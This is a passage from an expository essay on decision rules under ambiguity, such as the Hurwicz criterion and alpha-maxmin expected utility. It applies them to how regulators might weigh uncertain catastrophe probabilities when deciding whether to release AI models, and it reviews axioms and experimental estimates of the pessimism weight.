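Gustafsson thinks the merging condition should be dropped. Critics of the Laplace rule, including Binmore, object that its verdicts depend on how one divides up the states. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this defect, but he has no settled way of dividing them up. He considers counting two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably make the number of states extremely large.

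The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats the theorem as a step towards rejecting all rules for choosing without probabilities. In his example, you are offered a deal on a bag of unknown contents. You lose a penny if it contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, and otherwise you win a million pounds. Under maximin, you refuse the deal. The Hurwicz criterion does much better, because you accept at any alpha below about 0.99999999 (counting money as utility). But if the tetrahedron would cost you a million pounds instead of a penny, you refuse at any alpha above 0.5, however implausible it is that the bag contains one.

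That example works because we know something about the bag, namely that tetrahedra with green initials are rare. The economist Eric Maskin classes relabelling as a condition meant to capture the idea of ignorance, rather than one that is arguably reasonable in any case. Relabelling is hard to defend when the evidence favours one state over another. With AI, people usually have some evidence about the rival hypotheses, even if it is too thin for precise probabilities. Someone who finds the 5% hypothesis much better supported than the 25% one has no reason to accept the first step of the proof, and without that step the proof doesn't support ignoring the middle.

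### More weights instead of one

Pettigrew answers the problem of the ignored middle by widening the rule. His generalised criterion ranks an option's possible values from worst to best and gives each place in the ranking its own weight, with the weights adding to 1. He drops merging and adds conditions on how preferences behave when one adds options together, scales them up, or approaches them by small steps. Strict dominance is consistent with these conditions and requires every weight to be above zero.

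With weights of 0.5 on the highest risk, 0.2 on the middle one and 0.3 on the lowest, the release has a weighted probability of 13.5% without the filter and 12.7% with it. If the limit were 13%, the model would be released only with the filter.

These weights are invented, and the axioms don't supply better ones. With three hypotheses, a regulator has to choose two numbers, where the original rule required one. With ten hypotheses, the regulator has to choose nine. The axioms also don't connect the weights for three hypotheses with those for four, so a regulator who learned of another credible hypothesis would have to choose the weights again.

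Denœux, who calls this family of rules ordered weighted averages, describes Ronald Yager's proposal to fix an overall degree of optimism and then make the weights as even as that degree allows. This makes the weights depend on one number again, the degree of optimism, which is still a free choice. An optimism of 0.2, comparable to an alpha of 0.8, gives weights of about 0.68 on the worst of three cases, 0.24 on the middle and 0.08 on the best. The filter then lowers the weighted probability from 18.2% to 17.3%. At an optimism of 0.5 all the weights are equal, so the rule is an ordinary average and life on Mars matters again.

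### What makes the weight constant

Hurwicz's theorem allows the weight to change from one decision to the next, so a fixed alpha needs further conditions. Hurwicz never gave a set of conditions that singled out his own criterion. According to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, John Milnor did so in "Games against Nature".

Huynh, Hu and colleagues give a short argument for where the constant comes from in *On Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*. They consider someone who knows only that an option's value lies between a lower and an upper limit. They assume that this person can rank any two such intervals, and that a ranking that holds throughout two converging sequences of intervals also holds for their limits. They also assume that the ranking doesn't change if all the values are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

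Now find the sure amount that the person considers exactly as good as "somewhere between 0 and 1". Call this fair price k. Every other interval is a stretched and shifted copy of the interval from 0 to 1, so the fair price must stretch and shift with it:

fair price = lower limit + k × (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the Hurwicz criterion, with an alpha of 1 − k. Someone who would swap the interval from 0 to 1 for a sure 0.3 has an alpha of 0.7. So the argument reduces the choice of alpha to the choice of a sure value to swap for that interval, but it gives no reason to choose one value over another.

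The assumption about stretching is also stronger than it looks. Huynh and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a comparison of profits shouldn't depend on whether we count in dollars or euros. But changing the currency leaves the options the same, whereas multiplying every payoff by a billion creates new ones. A person could be neutral about ambiguity when a hundred dollars is at stake and very averse to it when the worst case is human extinction, without making any mistake about units.

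Huynh and colleagues also ask how alpha should vary within a group. They consider two ways to work out the spread of the group's fair prices when new information narrows an interval, and show that both give the same answer only if alpha is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of people who would approve a release would then equal its break-even weight, so a tenth of the group would approve a release with a break-even weight of 0.10. But requiring the two methods to agree seems hard to justify, because one of them keeps only the people whose original price falls inside the narrower interval, when one would expect everyone to set a new price. Even if the requirement were sound, it would describe the group's disagreement without showing who was right.

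### Weights that depend on the evidence or the stakes

Jean-Yves Jaffray's theory, which Denœux sets out, lets the weight vary. It applies to evidence expressed as Belief and Plausibility, as with the half-seen die in Lohn's example. Jaffray extended the standard axioms of expected utility to such evidence and added a form of dominance. Suppose we know only which set an outcome lies in. We should then consider one set at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's worst and its best is at least as good as the other's best.

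The result is an average in which each portion of ignorance counts only through the worst and best outcomes it leaves open. The weight on the worst outcome, Jaffray's "local pessimism index", can vary with those two outcomes. The index is the probability alpha at which you would be indifferent between two prospects. In the first, you know only that the outcome will be somewhere between the worst and the best. In the second, you get the worst with probability alpha and the best otherwise.

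So someone could have an index of 0.5 for the pair "no harm" and "a billion-dollar accident", and 0.9 for "no harm" and "extinction". If a release can only end in catastrophe or no catastrophe, there is only one pair, so a single alpha is enough and the familiar formula for q applies. Letting the index differ between pairs matters when catastrophes come in different sizes. The axioms don't determine the numbers in either case, and the more general version leaves more of them to choose.

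Thomas Strat, whose work Denœux also reviews, proposed interpreting alpha as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. On this reading, evidence could show that an alpha was too high or too low. But a person with good evidence about how the ambiguity will resolve could already have used it to narrow the range.

Ma and colleagues propose a way to calculate alpha. They set it equal to a standard measure of how unspecific the evidence is, so that more ambiguity means more caution. When the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, this measure is the gap between Plausibility and Belief, U − L. For a range of 0.1% to 25%, alpha is 0.249 and q is 6.3%.

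The proposal calls for far too little caution when experts disagree about the probability of a rare catastrophe. For a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, alpha is only about 0.001, and q is about 1 in 500,000. The regulator would be almost entirely optimistic even though the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, because the gap between them is small in absolute terms. Denœux credits the proposal with avoiding Ellsberg's paradox and a later one, but otherwise calls it weakly justified.

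### Axioms for sets of probabilities

The newer rule, alpha-maxmin expected utility, has its own foundations. Economists ask what pattern in a person's choices would show that they are following the rule.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, wanted to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from the person's reaction to it. They call a preference unambiguous if it still holds after both options are mixed with any third option, in any proportion. They show that a set of probability distributions represents these preferences, and take that set to be the ambiguity the person perceives. One more axiom yields alpha-maxmin over the same set, with a constant alpha.

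*The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) shows that this foundation is incomplete. When there are finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin preference satisfies the axioms only if alpha is 0 or 1. The paper also gives an example showing that the axioms can hold when the states form a continuum.

A release with two possible outcomes shows why intermediate values of alpha violate the 2004 axioms. Suppose the credible range for the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% to 25% and alpha is 0.75. The person evaluates the release as if catastrophe had a probability of 18.8%, and a wager that pays out on catastrophe as if it had a probability of 6.3%. Their choices therefore reveal a range of 6.3% to 18.8%, which is narrower than the original range. The axioms require the two ranges to be the same, which happens only when alpha is 0 or 1.

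These axioms restrict alpha, but they are a poor argument for extreme weights. The restriction comes from a particular way of inferring the range from a person's choices, and it applies to complete optimism as much as to complete pessimism.

Hartmann's *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021), later revised as *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (2023), gives axioms that work for every alpha except 0.5. They use pairs of options that hedge each other perfectly, so that an equal mix of the two has the same value in every state. Improving one option in every state therefore means worsening the other by the same amounts. One axiom limits the ratio between the value a person puts on the improvement and the value they put on avoiding the matching loss. Neither value can be more than 1.5 times the other at an alpha of 0.6, or more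 than 9 times the other at 0.9.

The axioms include the value of alpha, so one has to specify it before testing whether someone's choices fit. Each alpha has its own set of axioms, and no set contains another. Hartmann mentions a version that requires only that some alpha fit, but finds it less compelling because it is hard to test and the representation is no longer unique. The axioms leave out 0.5, which is awkward because that is the weight of someone neutral towards ambiguity in the urn example. People who follow a different rule, such as judging every option by the second best of three outcomes, can also satisfy the obvious axioms for 0.5.

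### Forced choices

*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) models each person with two rankings. The first, uncontroversial ranking places one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every credible distribution. The second covers every pair of options because it records what the person does when forced to choose. If the credible probabilities of catastrophe range from 0.1% to 25% and the limit is 5%, the uncontroversial ranking doesn't settle whether to release, but a regulator still has to choose.

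Their main axiom connects the two rankings by comparing options with sure payoffs. Option A is more secure than option B if A uncontroversially beats every sure payoff that B does. A has more potential than B if every sure payoff that uncontroversially beats A also beats B. If A is more secure and has more potential, a person forced to choose must consider A at least as good as B. Together with fairly standard conditions on each ranking, this axiom gives alpha-maxmin.

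An option's security is its worst-case expected utility, and its potential is its best-case expected utility. The axiom therefore assumes for expected utilities much the same thing that Hurwicz derived for outcomes. The rule still gives no credit for the filter that helps only under the middle hypothesis.

The uncontroversial ranking identifies the set of distributions, so alpha has a definite value for each person who perceives some ambiguity. Forced choices alone would not determine alpha, because different combinations of alpha and the set can produce the same choices. But the axioms allow any value from 0 to 1.

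Some stronger axioms fix the value of alpha. Gilboa and colleagues had earlier proposed one called caution, which requires choosing a sure payoff over any option that is not uncontroversially at least as good. In the simple release problem, withholding is the sure payoff, so caution requires withholding unless release is at least as good under every credible probability. Frick and colleagues explain that caution leads to an alpha of 1. They also show that alpha must be 1 if greater security is always enough to settle a choice, and 0 if greater potential is always enough. These axioms come very close to restating the attitude they are supposed to justify. Someone who wanted to give the best case some weight would reject caution unless there were a separate moral reason to accept it.

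Other recent derivations of the rule also leave alpha unspecified. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) starts with a person who ranks one option above another only if its worst case and its best case are both better. If that person must also rank the remaining pairs, and does so under standard conditions, the result is alpha-maxmin with a single alpha for all options. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) obtains the rule by combining the preferences of two selves within one person, with alpha determining how much influence each has. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill, 2019) identifies a person's alpha from a richer set of choices, including options whose stated chances are imprecise, but again alpha can be anything from 0 to 1.

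The axioms don't even require a person to keep the same alpha after learning something new. Frick and colleagues consider someone who updates every credible distribution by Bayes' rule. Their axiom for this case allows any alpha afterwards, and they suggest that people might become more or less pessimistic after a surprise. Keeping alpha fixed requires another condition. In one special case, where the set of distributions is a blend of a single distribution and total ignorance, the change in alpha depends on the updating method. A generalised form of Bayes' rule leaves alpha unchanged, the Dempster–Shafer method raises it, and an "optimistic" method lowers it. A regulator who announced an alpha of 0.6 before a safety evaluation could therefore apply 0.8 to the results without violating Frick and colleagues' basic axioms.

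## Can the weight be separated from the range and the risk limit?

If the axioms don't determine the pessimism weight, alpha, a regulator's past decisions may not reveal it either. Each approval or refusal also depends on the credible range and the risk limit, and a change in either can have the same effect on the verdict as a change in alpha. Even with a long record of decisions, others may therefore be unable to identify the regulator's alpha in order to copy or dispute it.

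### Two agencies with identical choices

Suppose Agency A thinks the evidence leaves open a 5% to 15% chance that a release leads to catastrophe. It looks only at the worst case, so its alpha is 1 and it treats the risk as 15%. Agency B thinks the evidence leaves open a 0% to 20% chance, and its alpha is 0.75. It also treats the risk as 15%, because 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 0% = 15%.

A bet on catastrophe doesn't distinguish the agencies either. When a bet pays out only if the catastrophe happens, alpha applies to the bottom of the range. Agency A values the bet as though the probability were 5%, and so does Agency B, because 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% = 5%. If an option's payoff depends only on whether the catastrophe happens, these two figures determine its value, so the agencies rank all such options identically.

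Frick and colleagues prove how far this problem extends. If a person perceives some ambiguity, their choices reveal whether alpha is above, below or equal to 0.5. They usually don't reveal its value, because many pairs of weight and probability set produce the same choices. Take two weights above 0.5, and call the smaller one α₁ and the larger one α₂. They produce the same choices if the set that goes with α₁ is an expansion of the set that goes with α₂, by the factor

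γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2 × α₁ − 1).

The factor γ is the sum of the two weights minus 1, divided by one less than twice the smaller weight. Expanding a range by γ moves each end outward by γ − 1 times the range's width. For the two agencies, γ is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so each end of Agency A's range moves outward by half its ten-point width, which gives Agency B's range. A mirror-image formula applies to weights below 0.5.

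When only one event matters, only the midpoint of the range and the product (α − 0.5) × (U − L) can be inferred from choices. Both agencies have a midpoint of 10% and a product of five percentage points. Other combinations of α, L and U give the same two values.

| Alpha | Credible range | Risk used for the release | Probability used for the wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% to 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 3.75% to 16.25% | 15% | 5% |
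| 0.8 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0% to 20% | 15% | 5% |

The list stops at 0.75 because an alpha of 0.7 would need a range from −2.5% to 22.5%, and a probability can't be negative. Hartmann proves that the weights compatible with a person's choices always form a closed interval, here from 0.75 to 1. Unless alpha is 0.5, the widest compatible set gives some possible event a probability of zero, as Agency B's range does for catastrophe.

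Hartmann traces the two ends of the interval to his axioms. The lower end comes from an axiom that caps the ratio of the value of avoiding a loss to the value of an equal gain at α / (1 − α). Both agencies value a gain of 1 in the event of catastrophe at 0.05, and avoiding a loss of 1 at 0.15. That ratio of 3 rules out any α between 0.5 and 0.75. His other axiom sets the upper end. In his three-state example, the same choices fit every weight from 0.625 to 1.

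We can learn even less from a regulator's actual record, because it contains approvals and refusals but no bets on catastrophe. At most, we can infer that the regulator treats the risk as 15%. That would fit an alpha of 0.5 with a range of 0% to 30%, or an alpha of 0.3 with a range of 0% to 50%, so we can't even tell which side of 0.5 the regulator's alpha is on.

Experimenters face the same problem. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyse choices among three assets, each paying out in a different state. One state has a known probability of 1/3, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose a subject acts as though the uncertain asset they hold less of has a 1/2 chance of paying out and the other a 1/6 chance. This fits an alpha of 0.75 if the subject thinks each uncertain state could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, but an alpha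 of 1 if they think the probabilities lie between 1/6 and 1/2. Assuming the widest possible range therefore gives a lower alpha for an ambiguity-averse subject than assuming a narrower range.

### New evidence can split the agencies

Even if the agencies make the same choices now, it matters which description is right, because new evidence can lead them to different choices. Suppose new research convinces both that the chance of catastrophe is at most 10%. Agency A's range is now 5% to 10%, and it treats the risk as 10%. Agency B's range is 0% to 10%, and it treats the risk as 7.5%. If the limit is 8%, Agency A refuses the release and Agency B approves it.

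Frick and colleagues give an example in which the same thing happens when people update every distribution by Bayes' rule and keep their alpha fixed. Suppose the agencies run a safety test that is four times as likely to raise an alarm for a model that would cause a catastrophe as for one that wouldn't, and it raises an alarm. Bayes' rule raises Agency A's figure from 15% to 41%. It raises Agency B's upper figure from 20% to 50% and leaves its lower figure at 0%, so Agency B treats the risk as 37.5%.

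### Alpha against the risk limit

Even if everyone agrees on the range from L to U, one verdict isn't enough to distinguish the effect of α from that of the risk limit T. A release passes when L + α × (U − L) is at most T. Raising α by d adds d × (U − L) to the left-hand side, which has the same effect on the verdict as lowering T by that amount.

With the earlier range of 0.1% to 1.5% and a limit of 1%, raising alpha from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the weighted probability from 0.8% to 0.94%, which leaves a margin of 0.06 percentage points. Keeping alpha at 0.5 and lowering the limit to 0.86% leaves the same margin. A regulator could describe the smaller margin as greater pessimism about the evidence or as a lower tolerance for catastrophe, and the verdict would be the same.

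The trade-off between alpha and the limit T depends on the width of the range, though, so decisions about models with different ranges can help separate the two. With a range of 0.1% to 25%, raising alpha by 0.1 is equivalent to lowering the limit by about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than a 1% limit itself. When the probability is known precisely, alpha has no effect, and the decision depends only on T.

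Suppose a regulator accepts well-measured risks of catastrophe up to 1%, approves a model whose estimated risk ranges from 0.1% to 1.2%, and refuses one whose range is 0.1% to 1.5%. The approval implies that the regulator's pessimism weight, alpha, is at most 0.82, and the refusal implies that it is above 0.64. The hard part in practice would be finding well-measured risks that show what limit the regulator accepts. Frontier AI has none of this size, and a limit borrowed from aviation or nuclear power would reflect the benefits of flights or electricity rather than those of AI.

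### Counting caution three times

Adjusting the range, alpha or the limit can have the same effect on the result, so people working on different steps can each add a margin for the same worry. If the evidence on a model leaves open a risk of 0.1% to 0.7%, the limit is 1%, and alpha is 0.5, the weighted probability is 0.4% and the model passes easily.

Now suppose the estimates make three people nervous. An analyst reports a high percentile of the worst scenario as the upper estimate U, raising it from 0.7% to 1.5%. A panel raises the pessimism weight alpha from 0.5 to 0.9. A regulator cuts the risk limit from 1% to 0.5%.

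| Precautions | Weighted probability | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 1% | release |
| Analyst only | 0.80% | 1% | release |
| Panel only | 0.64% | 1% | release |
| Regulator only | 0.40% | 0.5% | release |
| Analyst and panel | 1.36% | 1% | withhold |
| Analyst and regulator | 0.80% | 0.5% | withhold |
| Panel and regulator | 0.64% | 0.5% | withhold |
| All three | 1.36% | 0.5% | withhold |

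Each precaution alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but any two reverse it. All three together make the test 6.8 times as strict. To get the same effect from the limit alone, the regulator would have had to cut it from 1% to about 0.15%. The 1% limit implies that the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, while the lower limit implies about 680 times, a figure that nobody involved chose or had to defend.

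Double counting occurs when all three people respond to the same uncertainty without telling each other. A high percentile or strict limit can also have a separate justification. For example, the regulator may have cut the limit because the catastrophe would be worse than people had thought, which has nothing to do with the quality of the estimates.

Such margins can enter published risk models in many places. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using illustrative values for the other inputs, they calculate that to keep the added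 harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows. Starting from $1 trillion would halve that to about 0.75%, and starting from $100 billion would raise it to about 7.5%. Someone who saw only the 0.75% couldn't tell whether it came from a dangerous AI model or a cautious estimate of cybercrime damage.

The same paper proposes a trigger for extra safeguards that leans towards optimism. The safeguards apply when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on a simulated 32-step network attack is above zero. One model completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%. Using the lower end of a danger estimate amounts to an alpha of 0 for that input. This choice makes no difference here, because even one success puts the lower end above zero. But if the threshold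 were 5%, the safeguards would not apply to this model, even though it succeeded in 20% of its attempts.

### Where the size of the harm belongs

The risk limit, T = B / (B + C), already accounts for the size of the harm. If the loss C rises from 99 to 999 times the benefit B, the limit falls from 1% to 0.1%. This weakens the common argument that we should be more pessimistic about extinction than about ordinary accidents because more is at stake. Frick and colleagues' model also represents the value of outcomes in a utility function, separate from alpha, and Anterola and colleagues build severity into the threshold itself by basing it on expected harm.

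A larger loss also increases the effect of ambiguity at any fixed alpha above 0.5. Compared with a neutral evaluation, ambiguity lowers the value of release by (α − 0.5) × (U − L) × (B + C). For a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, an alpha of 0.7 and a benefit of 1, this reduction is 0.28 when the loss is 99 and 2.8 when it is 999. Someone who also raises alpha because the loss is larger is adjusting for its size a second time.

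That further adjustment could still be deliberate. You can test this by comparing a model with a known 0.8% chance of catastrophe to one with a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, which has the same midpoint. If the prospect of extinction makes you stricter about both, you want a lower limit. If it makes you stricter only about the second, even after you have set the limit, you want a higher alpha. Jaffray's local index allows for this second attitude because it can vary with the outcomes at stake. But you would need a reason specific to ambiguity about extinction, since the badness of extinction supports only a lower limit.

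### Fixing the range first

Frick and colleagues' remedy is to fix the range first, using the judgments a person finds uncontroversial. Forced choices then determine alpha.

For a release, one could keep the evidence fixed and ask about different limits. The lowest limit at which release is clearly acceptable is U, and the highest at which it is clearly not worth the risk is L. Between those limits the person is unsure, so we ask what they would do if they had to decide, and find the limit at which they switch. That limit is q, and

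α = (q − L) / (U − L).

Agencies A and B both switch at a risk limit of 15%. Agency A considers release clearly acceptable at that limit, but Agency B does so only at limits of 20% or higher. The formula therefore gives an alpha of 1 for Agency A and 0.75 for Agency B.

Frick and colleagues show that judgments about simple bets with two outcomes are enough for this purpose. They also show how to compare the weights of people who read the evidence differently. Suppose one regulator's range for a chemistry model matches another's range for a coding model. The regulator who needs the higher limit before approving has the higher alpha. To check that a judgment is uncontroversial, one could offer people the option to revise it later for a small fee. People with no doubts shouldn't want to pay it.

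*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) measures the range with bets alone. In its example, someone who has seen a few draws from a bag of yellow and green chips values a bet on yellow like a known 66% chance of winning, and a bet on green like a known 26% chance. These values fit a range of 50% to 90% for yellow with an alpha of 0.6, or 65% to 75% with an alpha of 0.9.

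To find out which is right, the experimenters use an urn of red and blue balls whose contents they only partly disclose. They look for an urn that makes the person indifferent both between betting on yellow and betting on red, and between betting on green and betting on blue. If that urn contains at least 50% red and at least 10% blue, the person's range for yellow is 50% to 90%. Alpha affects the bag and the urn in the same way, so it cancels out (unless it is exactly 0.5, when many urns fit). Abdellaoui and colleagues also elicited ranges for winter temperatures in Paris, then calculated each subject's alpha from ordinary bets and found a median of 0.80.

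They also compared this method with a simpler one, asking people to state a range, and the results matter for expert surveys. When half of the chips drawn so far were green, the median width of the range measured by bets was 64 percentage points after four draws and 10 points after a hundred. The median stated range was 50 points wide in both cases. So people who state a range may not narrow it enough as evidence accumulates, and a panel that applied a high alpha to such a range would be adding pessimism to a range that was already too wide.

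The betting method would be hard to use for a global catastrophe, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The method also assumes that a person has the same alpha for urns as for the event being bet on, which is doubtful if ambiguity about extinction troubles them more than ambiguity about coloured balls. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, avoids partly disclosed urns by letting people split a stake between an event and its opposite at different odds. But the version that recovers the exact range assumes maximin preferences (an alpha of 1).

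The remaining option is to ask experts structured questions, but current AI risk assessments rarely seem designed to support this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers mostly set acceptance criteria through capability thresholds, as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm. Assessments that do include a number may include only one. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a system is approved because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. If we read the score as a probability, it could be the top of a range from 0.02 to 0.18, and the system would pass at every alpha. It could also be the midpoint of a range from 0 to 0.36, and the system would fail at any alpha above about 0.69.

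To keep the three quantities separate, an assessment would report L and U before applying a weight or a limit. It would use central values for the inputs within each scenario, or list every safety margin, and it would derive T from harms and benefits as though the probability were known. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, already asks companies to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and they could include these figures in that justification. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. A company that cited this principle to widen the range, raise alpha and tighten the limit would be counting the same caution three times.

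A panel that separates the steps must still decide which estimates are credible. Frick and colleagues' uncontroversial judgments are those of one person, while a panel's members may agree on very little. Suppose a panel's estimates run from 0.1% to 1.5%, and alpha is 0.9. If the chair drops the highest estimate as an outlier and the next highest is 1%, the weighted probability falls from 1.36% to 0.91%. Keeping the outlier and lowering alpha to about 0.58 would have had the same effect. The panel therefore needs a rule for excluding estimates before it knows which verdict the rule would produce.

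## What weights do people reveal when probabilities are unknown?

Economists have estimated alpha by offering people small bets on boxes or urns whose contents they only partly know. The average estimates mostly fall between 0.51 and 0.61, slightly above the neutral weight of 0.5, but individuals differ widely. Almost all of this evidence concerns modest sums and moderate chances of winning, so it is a weaker guide to how people would judge a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe than to how they bet.

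### Matching an unknown bet with a known one

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,991 Americans. Each person chose between two boxes of 100 purple and orange balls, where drawing a purple ball might win them $15. Box K held 50 balls of each colour, and Box U held an unknown mix. The researchers then changed the number of purple balls in Box K, to 25 if the person had chosen Box K or 75 if they had chosen Box U, and asked again. After up to four rounds, they could closely estimate the person's matching probability, m, which is the known chance of winning at which the person no longer cares which box to draw from. Someone who is indifferent when Box K has 30 purple balls treats Box U like a 30% chance of winning.

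Suppose the person thinks the chance of winning from Box U lies between L and U. Under alpha-maxmin the matching probability is then

m = α × L + (1 − α) × U.

Alpha applies to the lower figure because this is a bet on winning. The value of $15 to the person cancels out, so the researchers don't need to measure attitudes to money.

One answer isn't enough to work out both alpha and the range of probabilities a person considers possible. The average matching probability for Box U was 48%, which implies an alpha of 0.52 if people thought any mix was possible, but 0.68 if they thought the chance was between 45% and 55%.

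Dimmock and colleagues therefore asked two more questions, using boxes with balls of ten colours. In one, a single colour won, and in the other, any of the remaining nine did. They assumed that people start from an even split between colours but have only limited confidence in it. Let π be the chance of winning under an even split, and let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how much ambiguity the person perceives. The range then runs from (1 − δ) × π to (1 − δ) × π + δ, and the matching probability is

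m = (1 − δ) × π + (1 − α) × δ.

This is a straight line in π. Its slope gives δ, and its intercept then gives alpha. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.596 and an intercept of 0.177, so δ is 1 − 0.596, or 0.404, and alpha is 1 − 0.177 / 0.404, or about 0.56.

The researchers checked people's consistency twice by repeating versions of the first question, and 42% contradicted an earlier choice at least once. But among the 1,232 who passed both checks, alpha was 0.55 and δ was 0.45, so careless answers don't seem to explain the average.

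### How far the estimates agree

Dimmock and colleagues cite three other estimates, from Ahn and colleagues, Potamites and Zhang, and Baillon and colleagues. In *The Ambiguity Triangle*, Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2015) stated the range on the screen, so they did not have to estimate it. In all five studies, alpha is the weight on the worst case.

| Study | Participants | Average alpha | Perceived range |
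|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 154 students | 0.515 | not estimated |
| Burghart and colleagues | 120 of 203 people in Zurich | 0.53 | stated to participants |
| Potamites and Zhang | Chinese investors | 0.556 | not estimated |
| Dimmock and colleagues | 2,991 Americans | 0.56 | estimated, δ = 0.40 |
| Baillon and colleagues | 64 students | 0.61 | estimated, δ = 0.51 |

Older experiments suggest a similar figure. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) reports that people in Ellsberg-type experiments have typically valued a bet on the unknown urn less than the same bet on the known urn, by about 14% of the known bet's expected payoff. If we treat utility as proportional to money and assume that people consider every mix of colours in the unknown urn possible, this corresponds to an alpha of 0.57. This conversion is rough, and Cubitt and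 colleagues warn against comparing alpha directly with the ambiguity parameters of other models.

The agreement partly reflects shared assumptions. Dembo and colleagues reanalysed data from Ahn's 154 students, who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. They estimated the alpha that best fitted each student's choices, without assuming a particular utility function. Nearly all the estimates were below 0.65, and few were below 0.45. But when several values fitted equally well, the researchers chose the one closest to 0.5, which makes people look more neutral. They also assumed the widest possible range of probabilities. If the range were half as wide, an estimate of 0.65 would become 0.80.

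This may help explain why Abdellaoui and colleagues, who measured each person's range, found a median alpha of 0.80, although their subjects and events also differed.

The way researchers pay participants may also lower the estimates. In many experiments, they ask a series of questions and pay for one chosen at random. A participant can then hedge by betting on red in one question and black in another, which removes some of the intended ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, though they think it had little effect on Ahn's students, who would have found hedging difficult. Dimmock and colleagues also used this method. If it halved aversion in their survey without affecting the perceived range, correcting for this would raise the average alpha from 0.56 to about 0.62.

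### How much people differ

The average weight is slightly above 0.5, but people differ a lot. In Dimmock and colleagues' first question, 52% of people preferred the known box, 38% preferred the unknown one and 10% were indifferent.

Burghart and colleagues studied these differences more closely. Their participants could win 60 or 20 Swiss francs. A typical option guaranteed a 20% chance of 60 francs and a 30% chance of 20 francs. The other 50% was unspecified, so the chance of winning 60 francs was between 20% and 70%. Participants chose from 25 menus of six such options, which offered different trade-offs between less ambiguity and better guaranteed odds.

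Someone with a constant alpha should accept the same rate of trade on every menu. About 60% of participants (120 people) passed a test of this, which required at least 20 of their 25 choices to fit the pattern. Only 33 people fitted it perfectly. A statistical model then sorted the 120 into three groups:

- 48% were averse to ambiguity, with an alpha of 0.58.
- 30% were close to neutral, at 0.52.
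- 22% were ambiguity seeking, at 0.40.

The range and the limit determine whether these differences would change a release decision. With a range of 0.1% to 1.5% and a limit of 1%, all three groups would release the model, because their weights are below the break-even weight of 0.64. With the skeptics' and concerned forecasters' range of 0.1% to 25% and a limit of 10%, the averse and neutral groups would withhold it. The ambiguity-seeking group would release it, because its weighted probability is 9.9%, just under the limit.

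Some of the variation is associated with personal characteristics. In the American survey, alpha was about 0.07 to 0.08 higher for men than for women, and about 0.09 to 0.10 higher for people with a college degree than for people with only a high school qualification. Since the more educated were more averse, poor reasoning is unlikely to explain ambiguity aversion.

The order of the questions mattered about as much. Dimmock and colleagues randomly chose half of the participants to answer questions about known risks first, which raised their alpha by roughly 0.07 to 0.13. Thinking about clear odds apparently makes unclear odds less attractive. An AI risk panel that first discussed the well-measured failure rates of aircraft might therefore choose a higher alpha than one that began with AI, even if both panels viewed the evidence the same way.

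It would also help to know whether a person gives the same answers on another day. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides new data for studying this, including repeated measurements of some participants.

### Why aversion grows as winning becomes likelier

People who avoid ambiguity when they are likely to win often seek it when they are unlikely to win. The American survey shows this pattern.

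| Chance of winning under an even split | Average matching probability | Range implied by δ = 0.40 | Preferred known odds | Preferred unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 6% to 46% | 19% | 60% |
| 50% | 48% | 30% to 70% | 52% | 38% |
| 90% | 71% | 54% to 94% | 58% | 30% |

Dimmock and colleagues explain all three rows with a constant alpha of 0.56, rather than one that rises with the chance of winning. They can do this because the range of possible chances differs between rows. When one colour in ten wins, the true chance can't be much below 10% but could be far above it, so the best case raises the evaluation. When nine colours in ten win, the true chance could be far below 90% but not much above it. Under their formula, a person prefers known odds only if alpha is greater than 1 − π, which is 0.9 in the top row and 0.1 in the bottom one.

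A range of probabilities centred on the even-split figure can't explain these answers. When that figure is 10%, the range can't extend above 20% without its lower end falling below zero, but people on average treated that bet like a 24% chance.

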